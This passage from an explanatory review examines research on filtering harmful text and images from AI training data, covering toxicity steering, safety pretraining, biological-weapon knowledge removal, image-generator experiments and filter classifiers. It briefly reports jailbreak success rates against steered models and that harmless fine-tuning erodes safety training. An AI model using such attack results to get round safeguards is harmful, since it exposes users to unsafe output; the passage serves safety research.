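They first tested this on a toy model with four dimensions and 12 patterns to learn. Patterns that were rare in the training data were more entangled than the rest, and became less entangled as the team added examples of them. The evidence from the larger models is more modest. Simple classifiers applied to the models' internal activity detected toxic statements about one percentage point more accurately, on average, in the model trained with 25% 4chan text than in the one trained with none. The team also listed the 50 words closest to each model's "toxicity" direction. About 11 of them were toxic in the model trained with 4chan text, compared with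 about 6 in the model trained without it.

The team then tried to make the models less toxic, mainly through steering, which shifts a model's internal activity away from the toxic direction as it generates text. They gave the models 3,000 prompts from each of two collections and used Perspective to score the output's toxicity from 0 to 100. ToxiGen contains statements about 13 social groups, and RealToxicityPrompts contains unfinished sentences that tend to draw toxic endings.

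| Training data | Steering | Toxicity, ToxiGen | Toxicity, RealToxicityPrompts | Error in predicting ordinary text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 only | None | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| C4 only | Weak | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 |
| C4 only | Medium | 28.3 | 20.4 | 2.72 |
| C4 only | Strong | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| 10% 4chan | None | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| 10% 4chan | Weak | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| 10% 4chan | Medium | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
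| 10% 4chan | Strong | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |

Without steering, the model trained on 4chan was more toxic, which is consistent with the findings of Longpre and colleagues. With steering, it was less toxic than the model trained only on C4. The benefit was greatest at 10% 4chan text and shrank above that.

Steering also makes a model worse at predicting ordinary text, so the fairest comparison is between models whose predictions have worsened by a similar amount. Strong steering of the C4 model and medium steering of the 4chan model both raise the prediction error to nearly 2.9. At that level, the 4chan model is far less toxic on ToxiGen (8.2 against 19.8) but slightly more toxic on RealToxicityPrompts (14.3 against 13.3). The 4chan model's advantage is therefore large for statements about social groups, but it appears for general toxicity only with weaker steering.

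Few developers control their models by steering, so the results for ordinary tuning may matter more. Training on examples of good answers lowered the C4 model's ToxiGen score from 41.4 to 39.3 and the 4chan model's from 49.5 to 37.6, leaving the two almost level. Training on preferences between pairs of answers lowered the C4 model's score only to 38.9, but the 4chan model's to 27.5. On RealToxicityPrompts, the C4 model scored 29.7 and the 4chan model 13.0. Li and colleagues also attacked the models with 200 prompts designed to defeat their safeguards. With strong steering, 38.5% of the attacks worked on the 4chan model and 46% on the C4 model, a difference of 15 prompts that could be due to chance.

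The experiment doesn't quite test whether developers should stop filtering. Li and colleagues treat C4 as clean, but Mendu and colleagues estimate that 2.1% of its pages are toxic, so even the "0%" model was trained on some toxic text. The best result came from adding 10% 4chan text, more than twice the toxic share of an unfiltered crawl. 4chan is also mainly a source of hate and insults, so the result may not hold for pornography or self-harm.

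### Rewriting and tagging harmful text

*Safety Pretraining* compared filtering out harmful text with modifying it and keeping it in the training data. The researchers trained models of 1.7 billion parameters, mainly on educational web pages, after scoring each page for harm from 0 to 5. They rewrote pages scoring 1 to 3 so that the text explained the harm. For example, a page about a postcard of a lynching became a conversation in which a parent explains to a child what lynchings were. They turned pages scoring 4 or 5 into dialogues in which an assistant refuses a harmful request and gives its reasons, and then turned those dialogues into short moral lessons. They also inserted a warning tag throughout unsafe passages. When the trained model writes an answer, a program can discard any draft that makes the tag likely to come next.

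All the models then had the same safety tuning, after which they refused nearly every harmful request. The team next tuned them on school maths problems and measured how often each model complied with harmful requests. The models differed only after this further tuning. Companies that adapt models routinely tune them on harmless data like this, which is known to weaken safety training.

| Pretraining data | Harmful requests that succeeded |
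|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 38.8% |
| Only pages with a score of 0 | 43.8% |
| With rewritten pages | 33.6% |
| With rewritten pages and refusals | 25.1% |
| With rewritten pages, refusals and moral lessons | 20.0% |
| With all of these and warning tags | About 8% |

The 43.8% figure is surprising because the model trained on the safest pages was the easiest to misuse. The team argues that a model that has never seen harmful text doesn't learn how to respond to it. That may be right, but the filter kept only pages with a score of 0, so it removed mildly sensitive pages along with the dangerous ones, probably including much of what Mendu and colleagues would call Topical. The result is a reason to avoid removing everything sensitive, but it doesn't show what would happen if a developer removed only the worst pages. The five-point difference is also small compared with the gains from adding new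 text.

Those large gains come partly from teaching the model what to do and partly from changing what it reads about. Tagging worked well only during pretraining. When the team introduced the tags only during later tuning, about 30% of harmful requests succeeded. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) likewise found that safety material helps most if developers add it at the start of pretraining or about a fifth of the way through. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) also improved models' behaviour by adding artificial text, without filtering the rest of the data for that purpose.

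### Which harms models produce most

These experiments treat harmful text as one category, or nearly so. To compare categories, Mendu and colleagues built a test called HAVOC from 10,376 passages of web text. They cut each passage at the point where a model seemed most likely to continue it harmfully, then gave the first part to six base models, which had been pretrained but not safety-tuned. The models came from Google, Meta and Mistral and had 1 to 27 billion parameters. TTP, the team's prompted classifier, then labelled the models' continuations.

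On average, Mendu and colleagues counted 26.7% of the continuations as harmful. The table groups them by the label TTP gave the opening for the harm in question.

| Harm | Safe opening | Topical opening | Toxic opening | All openings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 1.4% | 10.7% | 79.9% | 8.0% |
| Self-inflicted harm | 2.5% | 14.8% | 72.0% | 6.3% |
| Illegal activities | 2.0% | 10.5% | 73.8% | 5.5% |
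| Ideological harm | 1.8% | 13.7% | 60.5% | 5.5% |
| Hate and violence | 1.0% | 7.3% | 64.8% | 3.7% |

(The paper describes the Topical column as including Safe openings too, but then the figures for all openings could not be lower than it.)

Sexual content ranks first overall, and hate and violence rank last. The figures for toxic openings are probably too high, though, because TTP labelled the opening and the continuation together, so a pornographic opening with a harmless continuation may still count as toxic. When the opening is Safe or Topical, self-inflicted harm ranks first. One ordinary-looking passage in the benchmark was about how only manufacturers had studied microwave ovens. A model continued it by claiming that the manufacturers weren't interested in the damage microwaves do to food and health, which TTP labelled as toxic.

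The overall ranking is the same as the ranking of toxic pages in Common Crawl, where sexual content is the most common and hate and violence is tied for last. But HAVOC can't show that models most often produce the kinds of harm that are most common in their training data, because it didn't vary that data. The six models were also trained on datasets that their makers had filtered in their own ways, and a filtered dataset can have a different ranking from Common Crawl. In FineWeb, for instance, self-inflicted harm is more common than sexual content.

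The match could come from the test itself. Mendu and colleagues took the test passages from the same 3 million pages they had used to measure prevalence. If pornography was common in those pages, the benchmark may contain more pornographic openings, which would raise the overall figure for sexual content regardless of what the models had learned. TTP also tends to miss hate and violence and to wrongly label text as self-harm, so the true gap between these two categories may be smaller.

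A proper test would train otherwise identical models on different amounts of one category, such as sexual text, and compare their output across all five categories. Friedrich and colleagues ran a similar experiment on image generators, but treated all unsafe images as a single group.

### Dangerous knowledge

Filtering looks much more effective when the aim is to keep a model from learning particular facts. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens, with and without text on biology that could help someone make a biological weapon. Their stricter filter removed 8 to 9% of the documents. The filtered model did about as well as the unfiltered one on general tests. On questions about the removed biology, it did no better than guessing when it judged each possible answer separately, though it did somewhat better when it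 could compare the options.

The filtered models also remained resistant to relearning the missing knowledge after the team trained them for 10,000 steps on 300 million tokens of the relevant science. Earlier safeguards, added after pretraining, had usually failed within a few hundred steps. This durability matters most for models that anyone can download and retrain.

However, the filtered models could still use dangerous information provided in the prompt. They answered questions well when given a scientific abstract that contained the answer, so a model with a search tool could look up much of what it had never learned. The questions also tested fairly harmless knowledge as a proxy for dangerous knowledge, and making a weapon takes far more than answering them.

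O'Brien and colleagues contrast their result with the two 2025 experiments on toxic text. They also tested models from *Safety Pretraining* and found that the filtered versions did not consistently resist further tuning better than the unfiltered ones. They suggest this is because facts are precise and come from few documents, while being rude or agreeing to help a criminal takes no special knowledge. A model can construct an insult from words it has seen in novels and news reports, but not a laboratory procedure. Longpre and colleagues' results fit this explanation, since removing 39% of C4 still left their model with a toxicity score of 55 on toxic openings, down from 85.

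This is still a hypothesis, because the experiments used different models, data and tests. If it's right, the effect of filtering should vary even within a single harm category. Removing a guide to smuggling drugs might keep a model from learning facts it can't get elsewhere, but removing a post that boasts about smuggling would do little, since the model can learn to boast from almost any other text. The starvation thread contains both methods and encouragement, so filtering it out might reduce a model's knowledge of the methods more reliably than its ability to imitate the encouraging tone.

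### Filtering and computing power

More computing power may weaken one of the main reasons for filtering, that better data makes a model more capable. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) compared an unfiltered sample of Common Crawl with five filtered versions. The lightest filter removed half the text by requiring common English words such as "the" and "of", while the strictest, a full quality pipeline, kept only 2.1%. The team trained models of many sizes on each version, repeating the data as often as was useful, and measured how well the models predicted text from three cleaner datasets.

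Small models did better with filtered data. But once a model had at least 330 million parameters and had trained for long enough, the unfiltered sample gave the best predictions. Large models even benefited from extra pages whose words had been shuffled into random order. This is probably because a large model has enough capacity to learn from low-quality text without confusing it with good text, and a shuffled page still shows which words tend to appear together.

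The first sample had only 670 million tokens. For larger samples, unfiltered data needed far more training to come out ahead. Training takes roughly

6 × parameters × tokens processed

basic calculations. From samples of up to 10 billion tokens, Mohri and colleagues projected that a 240-trillion-token version of Common Crawl would overtake a filtered version at about 10<sup>30</sup> calculations. That is about 2,000 times their figure for the largest training runs so far, and ten times a forecast they cite for 2030. The projection stretches the trend to a dataset 24,000 times larger than any they tested, so the date could be well off.

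The result has limited bearing on filtering for harm. The team mainly measured how well models predict clean text, and did not test what the models write, whether they refuse harmful requests or what dangerous facts they have learned. Training on all of Common Crawl could make a model better at predicting encyclopedia articles and also better at writing racist abuse. The study suggests that harmful pages needn't make a large model less capable, so developers will have to justify removing them on safety grounds. It also suggests that removing harmless pages by mistake could become a greater loss, if large models can learn something from almost any text.

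Misinformation may be an exception. Mohri and colleagues expect false statements to do damage at any scale, because a model trained often enough on the claim that Copenhagen is the capital of France will learn it. They searched Common Crawl for pages related to exam questions in four subjects and found at least ten times as many pages supporting the right answer as contradicting it. Those subjects included astronomy and genetics, though, and the ratio could be much worse for vaccines or elections.

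Quality filters also remove a lot of pornography, so developers who abandoned them would need another way to remove it. For now, developers still filter. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes removing "not safe for work" text and sensitive personal information before training, followed by separate safety tuning. The model's developers plan to add filters for individual harms.

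## How do unsafe training images affect image generators?

An image generator trained on unsafe pictures is more likely to produce unsafe ones when people ask for them. In the most careful experiment so far, removing every training image that a classifier had marked unsafe reduced unsafe output by about a fifth.

In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich and colleagues trained a 1.2-billion-parameter image generator separately on seven datasets. They started with 7.94 million captioned images, of which LlavaGuard, a classifier with nine harm categories, marked 96,000 (1.2%) as unsafe. To vary that share, they removed the unsafe images, added copies of them, or reduced the number of safe ones. They then had each model generate one image for each of 10,000 prompts, nine in ten of which were meant to produce unsafe images, and used LlavaGuard to classify the results.

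| Training images | Unsafe share | Unsafe images | Unsafe output, all prompts | Prompts seeking unsafe images | Ordinary prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.85 million | 0% | 0 | 16.6% | 18.3% | 1.2% |
| 7.94 million | 1.2% | 96,000 | 20.6% | 22.8% | 0.9% |
| 8.24 million | 5% | 412,000 (with copies) | 25.5% | 28.2% | 1.0% |
| 8.64 million | 9.6% | 829,000 (with copies) | 26.4% | 29.2% | 0.5% |
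| 1 million | 1.2% | 12,100 | 21.5% | 23.8% | 0.6% |
| 1 million | 9.6% | 96,000 | 26.2% | 29.0% | 1.5% |
| 100,000 | 1.2% | 1,200 | 23.5% | 26.0% | 1.4% |

The first few unsafe images matter most. Going from none to 1.2% added 4 percentage points of unsafe output, while going from 5% to 9.6% added less than one. Friedrich and colleagues fitted a curve to the results, where *s* is the unsafe share in percent:

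unsafe output (%) = 16.6 + 10.6 × s<sup>1.16</sup> ÷ (1.2<sup>1.16</sup> + s<sup>1.16</sup>).

The curve levels off at about 27% and is halfway up when the share is 1.2%. It fits well, but a good fit was likely because the curve has four adjustable parameters and the experiment tested only four shares.

### Share or number?

A dataset with a larger share of unsafe images usually has more of them too, because

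unsafe images = total images × unsafe share.

To separate the effect of the number of unsafe images from that of their share of the data, Friedrich and colleagues put the same 96,000 unsafe images into datasets of 7.94 million and 1 million images. Unsafe output was 20.6% with the larger dataset, where they were 1.2% of the data, and 26.2% with the smaller one, where they were 9.6%. When the team kept the share at 1.2% but cut the number of unsafe images from 96,000 to 12,100, unsafe output did not change significantly. Output was less safe with only 100,000 training images in total, possibly because they had too little variety.

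Friedrich and colleagues conclude that the share of unsafe images in a dataset matters and their number doesn't. However, every model trained for 100,000 steps on 256 images at a time, a total of 25.6 million image views, regardless of dataset size. Each image was therefore used about three times in the dataset of 7.94 million images and about 26 times in the dataset of 1 million. The same 96,000 unsafe images came up about 310,000 times in the first case and 2.5 million times in the second, so the model with the larger share of unsafe images also trained on them about eight times as often.

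The team tested this by training another model on 0.6% unsafe images for twice as long. This doubled the number of times the model was shown an unsafe image, to about 310,000, but its unsafe output rose only from 18.4% to 18.8%. The model trained on 1.2% unsafe images was shown unsafe images just as many times in its shorter training, and its unsafe output was 20.0% on the same prompts. This is some evidence that the share matters, but it comes from one run, and a gap of 1.2 points on 4,000 prompts could be due to chance.

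The result is also hard to apply to datasets with billions of images. If a filter caught 99% of the roughly 175 million images that LAION's classifier marked NSFW in LAION-5B, about 1.75 million would remain, only 0.03% of the dataset. *How Many Van Goghs Does It Take to Van Gogh?* (Verma, Rassin and colleagues, 2024) estimated that Stable Diffusion could imitate a particular face or art style once its training data had about 200 to 600 images of it. The study compared subjects within finished models instead of training new ones, so it is weaker evidence of cause and effect. But those few hundred images were among billions, which suggests that a model can learn something specific from a tiny share of its training data.

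### Ordinary prompts

A model trained on 1.2% unsafe images produced 20.6% unsafe output, which the paper describes as a "17-fold amplification". That ratio mostly reflects the choice of prompts. The team wrote or collected 1,000 prompts for each of LlavaGuard's nine categories, many of them from sites such as Civitai, where people share generators and prompts. On the other 1,000 prompts, which were ordinary, 0.9% of the same model's output was unsafe, slightly less than the share in its training data. If 1% of a service's prompts were for unsafe images, about 1.1% of its output would be unsafe at these rates.

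The ratio also makes little sense for the model trained on no unsafe images, since it would mean dividing 16.6% by zero. The 4-point difference between the two models is more useful.

On ordinary prompts, LlavaGuard flagged between 5 and 15 pictures per thousand, with no clear relation to the training data. Friedrich and colleagues treat these as noise. They may be right, but nine flagged pictures out of 1,000 are compatible with a true rate from about 0.4% to 1.7%, so the test could have missed a small effect, which would matter to a company that generates millions of pictures a day. The test may also have included few prompts like "aunty", which returned pornography when people searched LAION-400M.

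### What remains without unsafe images

The most surprising result is that 16.6% of the output was unsafe, possibly because LlavaGuard had missed some unsafe training images. To test this, the team kept only the images that LlavaGuard and three other classifiers all classified as safe. This removed another 14.7% of the data but only lowered unsafe output to 13.6%.

The text encoder may also contribute. This is a separate program, trained earlier on its own data, that turns a prompt into numbers for the generator to work from. *Safe-CLIP* (2023) describes a version of CLIP retrained to ignore the inappropriate parts of a sentence and preserve the rest. Friedrich and colleagues trained their generator with three different encoders:

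| Text encoder | Unsafe output, 1.2% unsafe images | Unsafe output, no unsafe images |
|---|---|---|
| T5-Gemma (standard) | 20.6% | 16.6% |
| CLIP | 18.5% | 14.7% |
| Safe-CLIP | 13.0% | 9.6% |

The paper emphasises the fall from 16.6% to 9.6%, but part of that comes simply from switching to CLIP. Safe-CLIP itself accounts for the fall from 14.7% to 9.6%, a reduction of about a third, which is still more than filtering achieved with any encoder. *SafeR-CLIP* (2025) presents a later encoder of the same kind and reports similar safety to Safe-CLIP, with further gains from adding safeguards that work during image generation.

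In the first version of their paper, Friedrich and colleagues attributed the remaining unsafe output to the encoder. They are more cautious in the revised version, because unsafe output did not fall when they tried to remove the encoder's "unsafe direction", the main difference between its numbers for unsafe prompts and for safe ones. They now think that the generator itself assembles unsafe pictures from safe parts. In *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025) point out that models can combine concepts they learned separately, and cite tests in which Stable Diffusion 2 produced explicit pictures although its developers had left images with high NSFW scores out of its training data.

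Some of the 16.6% could be false alarms. A quarter of the way through training, LlavaGuard flagged about a third of the pictures from the model trained without unsafe data, twice the share it flagged at the end. Most likely, it misclassifies half-formed pictures as unsafe. In another test, the team damaged a model by tuning it for too long and noticed that the resulting artifacts "trip the judge". The paper reports no human check of the final pictures, so the size of this error is unknown.

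Even when a model is trained without unsafe images, whether a prompt produces an unsafe picture depends partly on chance. The team ran 256 prompts through such a model 16 times each. It produced no unsafe pictures for 57% of the prompts, at least one but not all unsafe for 40%, and only unsafe pictures for 2%. A user who keeps retrying is therefore much more likely to get an unsafe picture than the rate per picture suggests.

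### Training on generated images

All seven datasets consisted of pictures from other generators. The largest source was a collection of 6 million images described in *FLUX-Reason-6M & PRISM-Bench* (2025). Fang, Yu and colleagues made the images with FLUX.1-dev, largely from rewritten LAION captions, and discarded blurry or distorted results. Black Forest Labs, the company behind FLUX, says in *Capable, Open, and Safe* (2026) that it filters nude and pornographic images from its training data. The unsafe pictures in the experiment may therefore be milder than those on the web. The 1.2% figure is the level in a set of generated pictures, although the paper on the experiment calls it the level of "uncurated web data".

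Friedrich and colleagues trained a model on 1.5 million real web images that LlavaGuard considered safe. It produced unsafe images 23.1% of the time, compared with 20.6% for a model trained on unfiltered generated images. The real-image dataset was smaller, but that probably doesn't explain the higher rate, because a model trained on half as many filtered generated images had a rate of 15.3%.

This confirms that a clean set of real images doesn't make a generator safe. But the team did not train a matching model on unfiltered real images, so nobody knows whether filtering them would reduce unsafe output by 4 points.

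### The judge and the luck of the run

*No Safe Dose* used LlavaGuard both to select the unsafe training images and to judge the output. The paper shares several authors with LlavaGuard, which Helff and colleagues developed from only 5,466 labelled images. Any harm that LlavaGuard misses goes uncounted in both the training images and the output. Longpre and colleagues' experiments on text have the same problem with Perspective.

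The other three classifiers flagged between 9.2% and 19.3% of the output from the model trained on no unsafe images, so the measured rate of unsafe output depends heavily on the classifier. But all three flagged more output from the model trained on 1.2% unsafe images, with a relative increase of 19 to 30%, compared with 24% for LlavaGuard.

The share of training images counted as unsafe also depends on the classifier. Llama Guard 3's image version flagged 12.8% of the original dataset, more than ten times LlavaGuard's 1.2%. A developer who uses a different classifier therefore can't look up their own percentage on the paper's curve.

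Two models trained on the same data can also behave differently if they start from different random points. Friedrich and colleagues trained five models on the dataset with 1.2% unsafe images and five on the one with none, then generated five sets of 10,000 pictures from each. The share of unsafe pictures ranged from 20.6% to 22.9% for models trained with unsafe images and from 11.4% to 20.1% for models trained without them. The ranges don't overlap, which is good evidence that filtering helps.

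The size of filtering's benefit is less certain. Unsafe output averaged between 14.5% and 19.3% for the five filtered models, against about 21.8% for the unfiltered ones, a benefit of roughly 2 to 7 points. The published results probably contain a copying error, since the first row and first column of each grid hold the same five numbers. That casts doubt on the averages, though the ranges don't overlap even without those numbers. With this much variation, the 0.9-point rise between 5% and 9.6% unsafe training images is too small to show whether unsafe output was still increasing.

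### Which categories respond most

Filtering affects nudity most, followed by sexual content. The table shows the percentage of all generated pictures that LlavaGuard placed in each category. The figures for the 1-million-image datasets come from the first version of Friedrich and colleagues' paper.

| Category | Share of the 96,000 unsafe images | 8 million, 0% unsafe | 8 million, 1.2% | 8 million, 9.6% (with copies) | 1 million, 1.2% | 1 million, 9.6% |
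|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity | 27.9% | 2.71 | 4.54 | 5.07 | 3.70 | 5.73 |
| Sexual content | 13.7% | 2.39 | 3.20 | 3.88 | 2.56 | 4.54 |
| Violence | 14.3% | 4.98 | 5.47 | 7.11 | 6.82 | 6.81 |
| Weapons and substance abuse | 37.5% | 2.92 | 3.72 | 3.68 | 3.42 | 4.10 |
| Animal cruelty | 1.6% | 1.00 | 1.35 | 1.99 | 1.86 | 1.69 |
| Disasters | 0.8% | 1.40 | 1.31 | 2.29 | 1.69 | 1.70 |
| Hate | 3.2% | 0.57 | 0.45 | 1.21 | 0.57 | 0.62 |
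| Criminal planning | 0.7% | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| Self-harm | 0.2% | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.38 |

Removing the unsafe images from the full dataset cut nudity by 40%, from 4.54% of generated pictures to 2.71%, which accounted for nearly half of the total reduction in unsafe output. Sexual content fell by a quarter and violence by about a tenth. Weapons and substance abuse made up the largest group of unsafe training images, but removing them brought less than half the reduction that removing nudity did.

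The two datasets of 1 million images can be compared more directly because they also have the same mix of unsafe categories. With eight times as many unsafe images in the training data, nudity and sexual content in the output each rose by about 2 percentage points, but violence did not rise. Violence was most common, at 8.6%, in the output of the model trained on 100,000 images, so dataset size may affect it more than the share of unsafe images does.

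Friedrich and colleagues suggest that a generator must be trained on images of naked bodies to depict them well, whereas hate depends more on context, which the text encoder may supply. They conclude that hate and self-harm "barely" respond to the training data. That conclusion is too strong because only about 190 of the 96,000 unsafe images showed self-harm, and removing so few could hardly have made a visible difference.

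However, self-harm and hate may both respond to training data when there is enough of it. In the datasets with copies, the team reached a 9.6% share by copying equal numbers of images from every category, which meant repeating each self-harm image several hundred times. Self-harm then rose from 18 pictures in 10,000 to 60, and hate from 45 to 121.

The counts for these categories are also less reliable. *UnsafeBench* tested eight image classifiers, not including LlavaGuard, and found an average F1 score of nearly 0.8 for sexual images but below 0.6 for hate, harassment and self-harm.

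### Image quality and later tuning

Filtering had no measurable effect on image quality. FID, a standard measure, compares statistical features of generated and real pictures, and lower scores are better. The model trained on no unsafe images scored 28.1, and the one trained on 1.2% unsafe images scored 27.9. The two models also scored nearly the same on how well their pictures matched the captions and how much people would probably like them.

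These tests used captions of everyday scenes, though, and removing 1.2% of the training images was unlikely to affect how well the model generated those scenes. The tests couldn't measure whether the filtered model had become worse at medical illustrations or war scenes. Switching from T5-Gemma to Safe-CLIP lowered the predicted-preference score, but switching to ordinary CLIP lowered it by about the same amount.

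Further tuning reduced the safety benefit of having no unsafe images in the training data. Developers often tune a finished generator on attractive pictures, so Friedrich and colleagues tuned all seven models on about 3,100 such pictures that none of the four classifiers had marked unsafe. Unsafe output rose in every model, including from 16.6% to 25.3% in the model with no unsafe training images and from 20.6% to 26.6% in the model whose training images were 1.2% unsafe. The gap between those two models shrank from 4 percentage points to 1.3, and the remaining gap is small enough to be due to chance.

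The team suspects that tuning made the pictures more realistic, and that LlavaGuard flags realistic pictures more often. A much shorter tuning run had almost the same effect on the filtered model. The Safe-CLIP model also became less safe, but it kept more of its advantage. 18.6% of its output was unsafe, compared with 24.5% for the standard encoder.

### Are newer generators less safe?

Friedrich and colleagues also tested 17 downloadable generators released between October 2022 and early 2026. Unsafe output rose by about 6 points a year, most steeply for hate and self-harm, while nudity stayed roughly level.

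Training data may not be the cause. The 17 generators also differ in size, design and later tuning, and newer ones follow prompts more closely, which may be why they produce more unsafe pictures. The trend is also not universal. *When Image Generation Goes Wrong* (Schneider and Hagendorff, 2024) tested ten popular versions of Stable Diffusion and found that the newest, Stable Diffusion 3, was the safest. About 55% of its pictures were safe, compared with an average of 36% for all ten.

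A generator's ranking also depends on which harms the test covers. Black Forest Labs, which employs Friedrich, hired a company to test its FLUX.2 models with prompts for sexual images of children and of real people who had not consented. People judged the images, and FLUX.2 failed less than a tenth as often as other leading downloadable models. Yet FLUX.2 models are among the 17 models in the rising trend, which covers all nine of LlavaGuard's categories.

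Friedrich and colleagues think nudity may have stayed level because companies filter it from their training data and leave other harms in. That would fit their finding that nudity responds most to filtering, but few of these companies publish enough about their data for anyone to check.

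## How do filters work, and which categories do they catch?

Stranisci and Hardmeier's *What Are They Filtering Out?* (2026) identifies eight main strategies developers use to keep harmful text out of pretraining data. The paper is based on 55 technical reports on English language models and datasets, most found through public leaderboards.

| Strategy | What developers do | Example |
|---|---|---|
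| Authoritative sources | Use only trusted collections, without further checks | BERT, trained on Wikipedia and a collection of books |
| Document seeding | Take pages that people have recommended | OpenWebText, pages linked from Reddit posts with at least three upvotes |
| Quality filter | Keep pages that resemble trusted text | GPT-3 |
| Toxicity classifier | Remove text with a high toxicity score | Dolma |
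| Rules | Remove text that contains listed words | C4 |
| Address blocklist | Remove pages from listed websites | RefinedWeb |
| Human involvement | Ask people to choose or check the data | BLOOM, whose makers held events where volunteers listed websites to crawl |
| Safety policy | Apply the company's own rules, described only in general terms | Google's Gemini |

The first three strategies select text that looks valuable and remove harm only as a side effect. To measure that effect, Stranisci and Hardmeier took sentences that mention a named person from an August 2024 crawl and ran seven filters on them. A quality filter that favours text like Wikipedia kept 85% of all the sentences, but 90.5% of those that word lists or toxicity classifiers had flagged. A filter that favours text like OpenWebText kept 55% of all sentences and 69.3% of the flagged ones. The flagged share of the data therefore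 rose by about 6% with the first filter and 26% with the second. (The paper's text gives 93.5% where its table gives 90.5%, which would make the first rise 10%.)

Developers have also become less open about their filters. The makers of early models such as BERT didn't address harmful text. Developers of a second generation often published both their filters and the results, as C4's makers did. Most recent reports describe filtering only in general terms. Google's Gemma report, for example, mentions "heuristics and model-based classifiers" but gives no details. The survey lists ten models whose reports don't mention filtering for harm, including GPT-4, Claude, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-2.

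Stranisci and Hardmeier conclude that developers have lost interest in filtering and now rely on later safety tuning. Their evidence better supports a decline in disclosure, because a company can filter its data without saying so. Two of the ten models, Alpaca and Zephyr, are tuned versions of other developers' models, so their makers had no pretraining data to filter. Rathi and Radford report that most leading developers do at least basic safety filtering.

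### Lists of addresses and words

An address blocklist takes the least computation of any filter, because a program only has to look up each page's domain in a list. Arnett and colleagues cite the public UT1 list as an example of the kind that the developers of FineWeb and Llama 3 used.

Address blocklists work less well on large sites with mixed content, where blocking the domain would remove everything. *Dolma* describes a finer blocklist for Reddit, covering 26,123 forums that Reddit had banned or that carried adult content, including any forum where more than 10% of posts had an NSFW tag. Reddit's users have no equivalent tag for racism or self-harm, so this method also works best for sexual content.

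The categories that a word blocklist catches depend on who wrote the list. When Stranisci and Hardmeier tried C4's list, the five most frequent matches were all sexual or anatomical words, such as "porn" and "nude". When they tried a list of hate terms from Hatebase, the top five included "slave" and "blacks", but also "married to", which is rarely hateful.

### Classifiers for comments and sentences

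fastText is a simple and very fast kind of text classifier that runs on ordinary processors. It learns a list of numbers for each word from labelled examples. To score a sentence, it averages the numbers for the words in it and converts the average into a probability. The two classifiers that *Dolma* describes, for hate and for NSFW text, are of this kind. They scored most sentences close to either 0 or 1.

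FastText mostly ignores word order, so it works well when harmful text has a distinctive vocabulary, as pornography and crude insults do. It would probably miss most of the forum thread on starvation, because a post such as "I skipped dinner again and I'm so proud" contains no unusual words and neither classifier has a category for self-harm.

Classifiers with similar purposes can remove different text. In Stranisci and Hardmeier's test, Dolma's hate classifier flagged 2,649 sentences. The classifier profanity-check, used by the makers of the Pile dataset, flagged 2,155, including only 36% of the sentences Dolma's classifier flagged. Perspective API flagged 459 at a threshold of 0.8, and profanity-check also flagged about 90% of those.

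Filters of different kinds overlap even less. *Dolma* reports that its quality, toxicity and duplicate filters mostly removed different text, so each one added to the total loss. The team therefore chose a loose toxicity threshold, although a stricter one produced a better model in tests. It planned to start future versions with more crawls so that enough text would remain after stricter filtering.

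### The end of Perspective API

Perspective API is still running in early December 2026 but will close at the end of the month. Jigsaw stopped considering access requests in February and is offering no direct help with moving to another tool. Hartmann and colleagues found 29 papers in which researchers had used Perspective to filter pretraining data, including work by Google and DeepMind.

It was never well suited to web pages. According to Hartmann and colleagues, it scored only the first 501 characters of a text, a limit its documentation didn't mention. If a developer submitted the whole starvation thread, the score would reflect only the first few sentences. Cutting pages into short pieces, as Mendu and colleagues did, avoids this problem.

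Jigsaw also retrained the model without numbering the versions, so its scores changed over time. When researchers rescored the RealToxicityPrompts dataset with a later version, about 10,000 prompts went from toxic to non-toxic and 232 went the other way, reducing the number of toxic prompts by 49%. A developer who applied the same threshold to the same data in different years could therefore have removed very different amounts of text.

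Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million pieces of text from 77 datasets, which will let researchers compare new classifiers with Perspective. They do not think any existing tool is an adequate replacement. Detoxify, the most widely used open alternative, was trained on Jigsaw's data and covers 7 languages, compared with Perspective's 18. OpenAI's moderation service is free, but OpenAI can change the model behind it without renaming it, which is how the problem with Perspective arose.

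### Classifiers for whole pages

A toxicity classifier made for comments can be unreliable on longer texts. *Pile of Law* (2022), which presents a 256-gigabyte collection of legal documents, tested this with 5,000 sentences that a classifier had rated as highly toxic. Including more of the surrounding text steadily lowered the scores, even for sentences that were toxic by any definition. Scoring each sentence separately avoids this problem but removes the context needed to tell a quotation from an endorsement.

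HarmFormer, the classifier that Mendu and colleagues built, processes up to 1,024 tokens at once, or roughly 750 words. They made it in four steps:

1. They started with the 3 million pages that they had labelled with TTP.
2. They selected about 258,000 of these, leaving out most of the safe ones. (The paper gives sizes for the training and test sets that add up to 281,000.)
3. They took Longformer, an existing language model with 149 million parameters that can handle long documents.
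4. They trained it to give each page five labels, one for each harm, choosing Safe, Topical or Toxic each time.

Raising the limit from 512 to 1,024 tokens improved the F1 score for toxic pages slightly, from 0.83 to 0.85. Training on whole pages helped much more. HateBERT, a model trained on hateful social media posts, caught 29% of the toxic pages before Mendu and colleagues retrained it on their data and 78% afterward.

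HarmFormer's results vary widely by category:

| Harm | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| Self-inflicted harm | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Illegal activities | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Ideological harm | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| Hate and violence | 0.59 | 0.44 |

HarmFormer misses 12 out of 100 toxic sexual pages and 56 out of 100 pages that promote hate or violence. About four in ten of the pages it flags as promoting hate or violence are false alarms.

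These scores measure agreement with TTP, which caught only 61% of the toxic pages on hate and violence in the expert test. If HarmFormer catches 44% of the pages TTP caught and hardly any of those it missed, its real recall is about 27%. The score for self-inflicted harm may also be too high, because TTP often applied that label wrongly and HarmFormer may have learned the same mistakes.

### Why news reports cause errors

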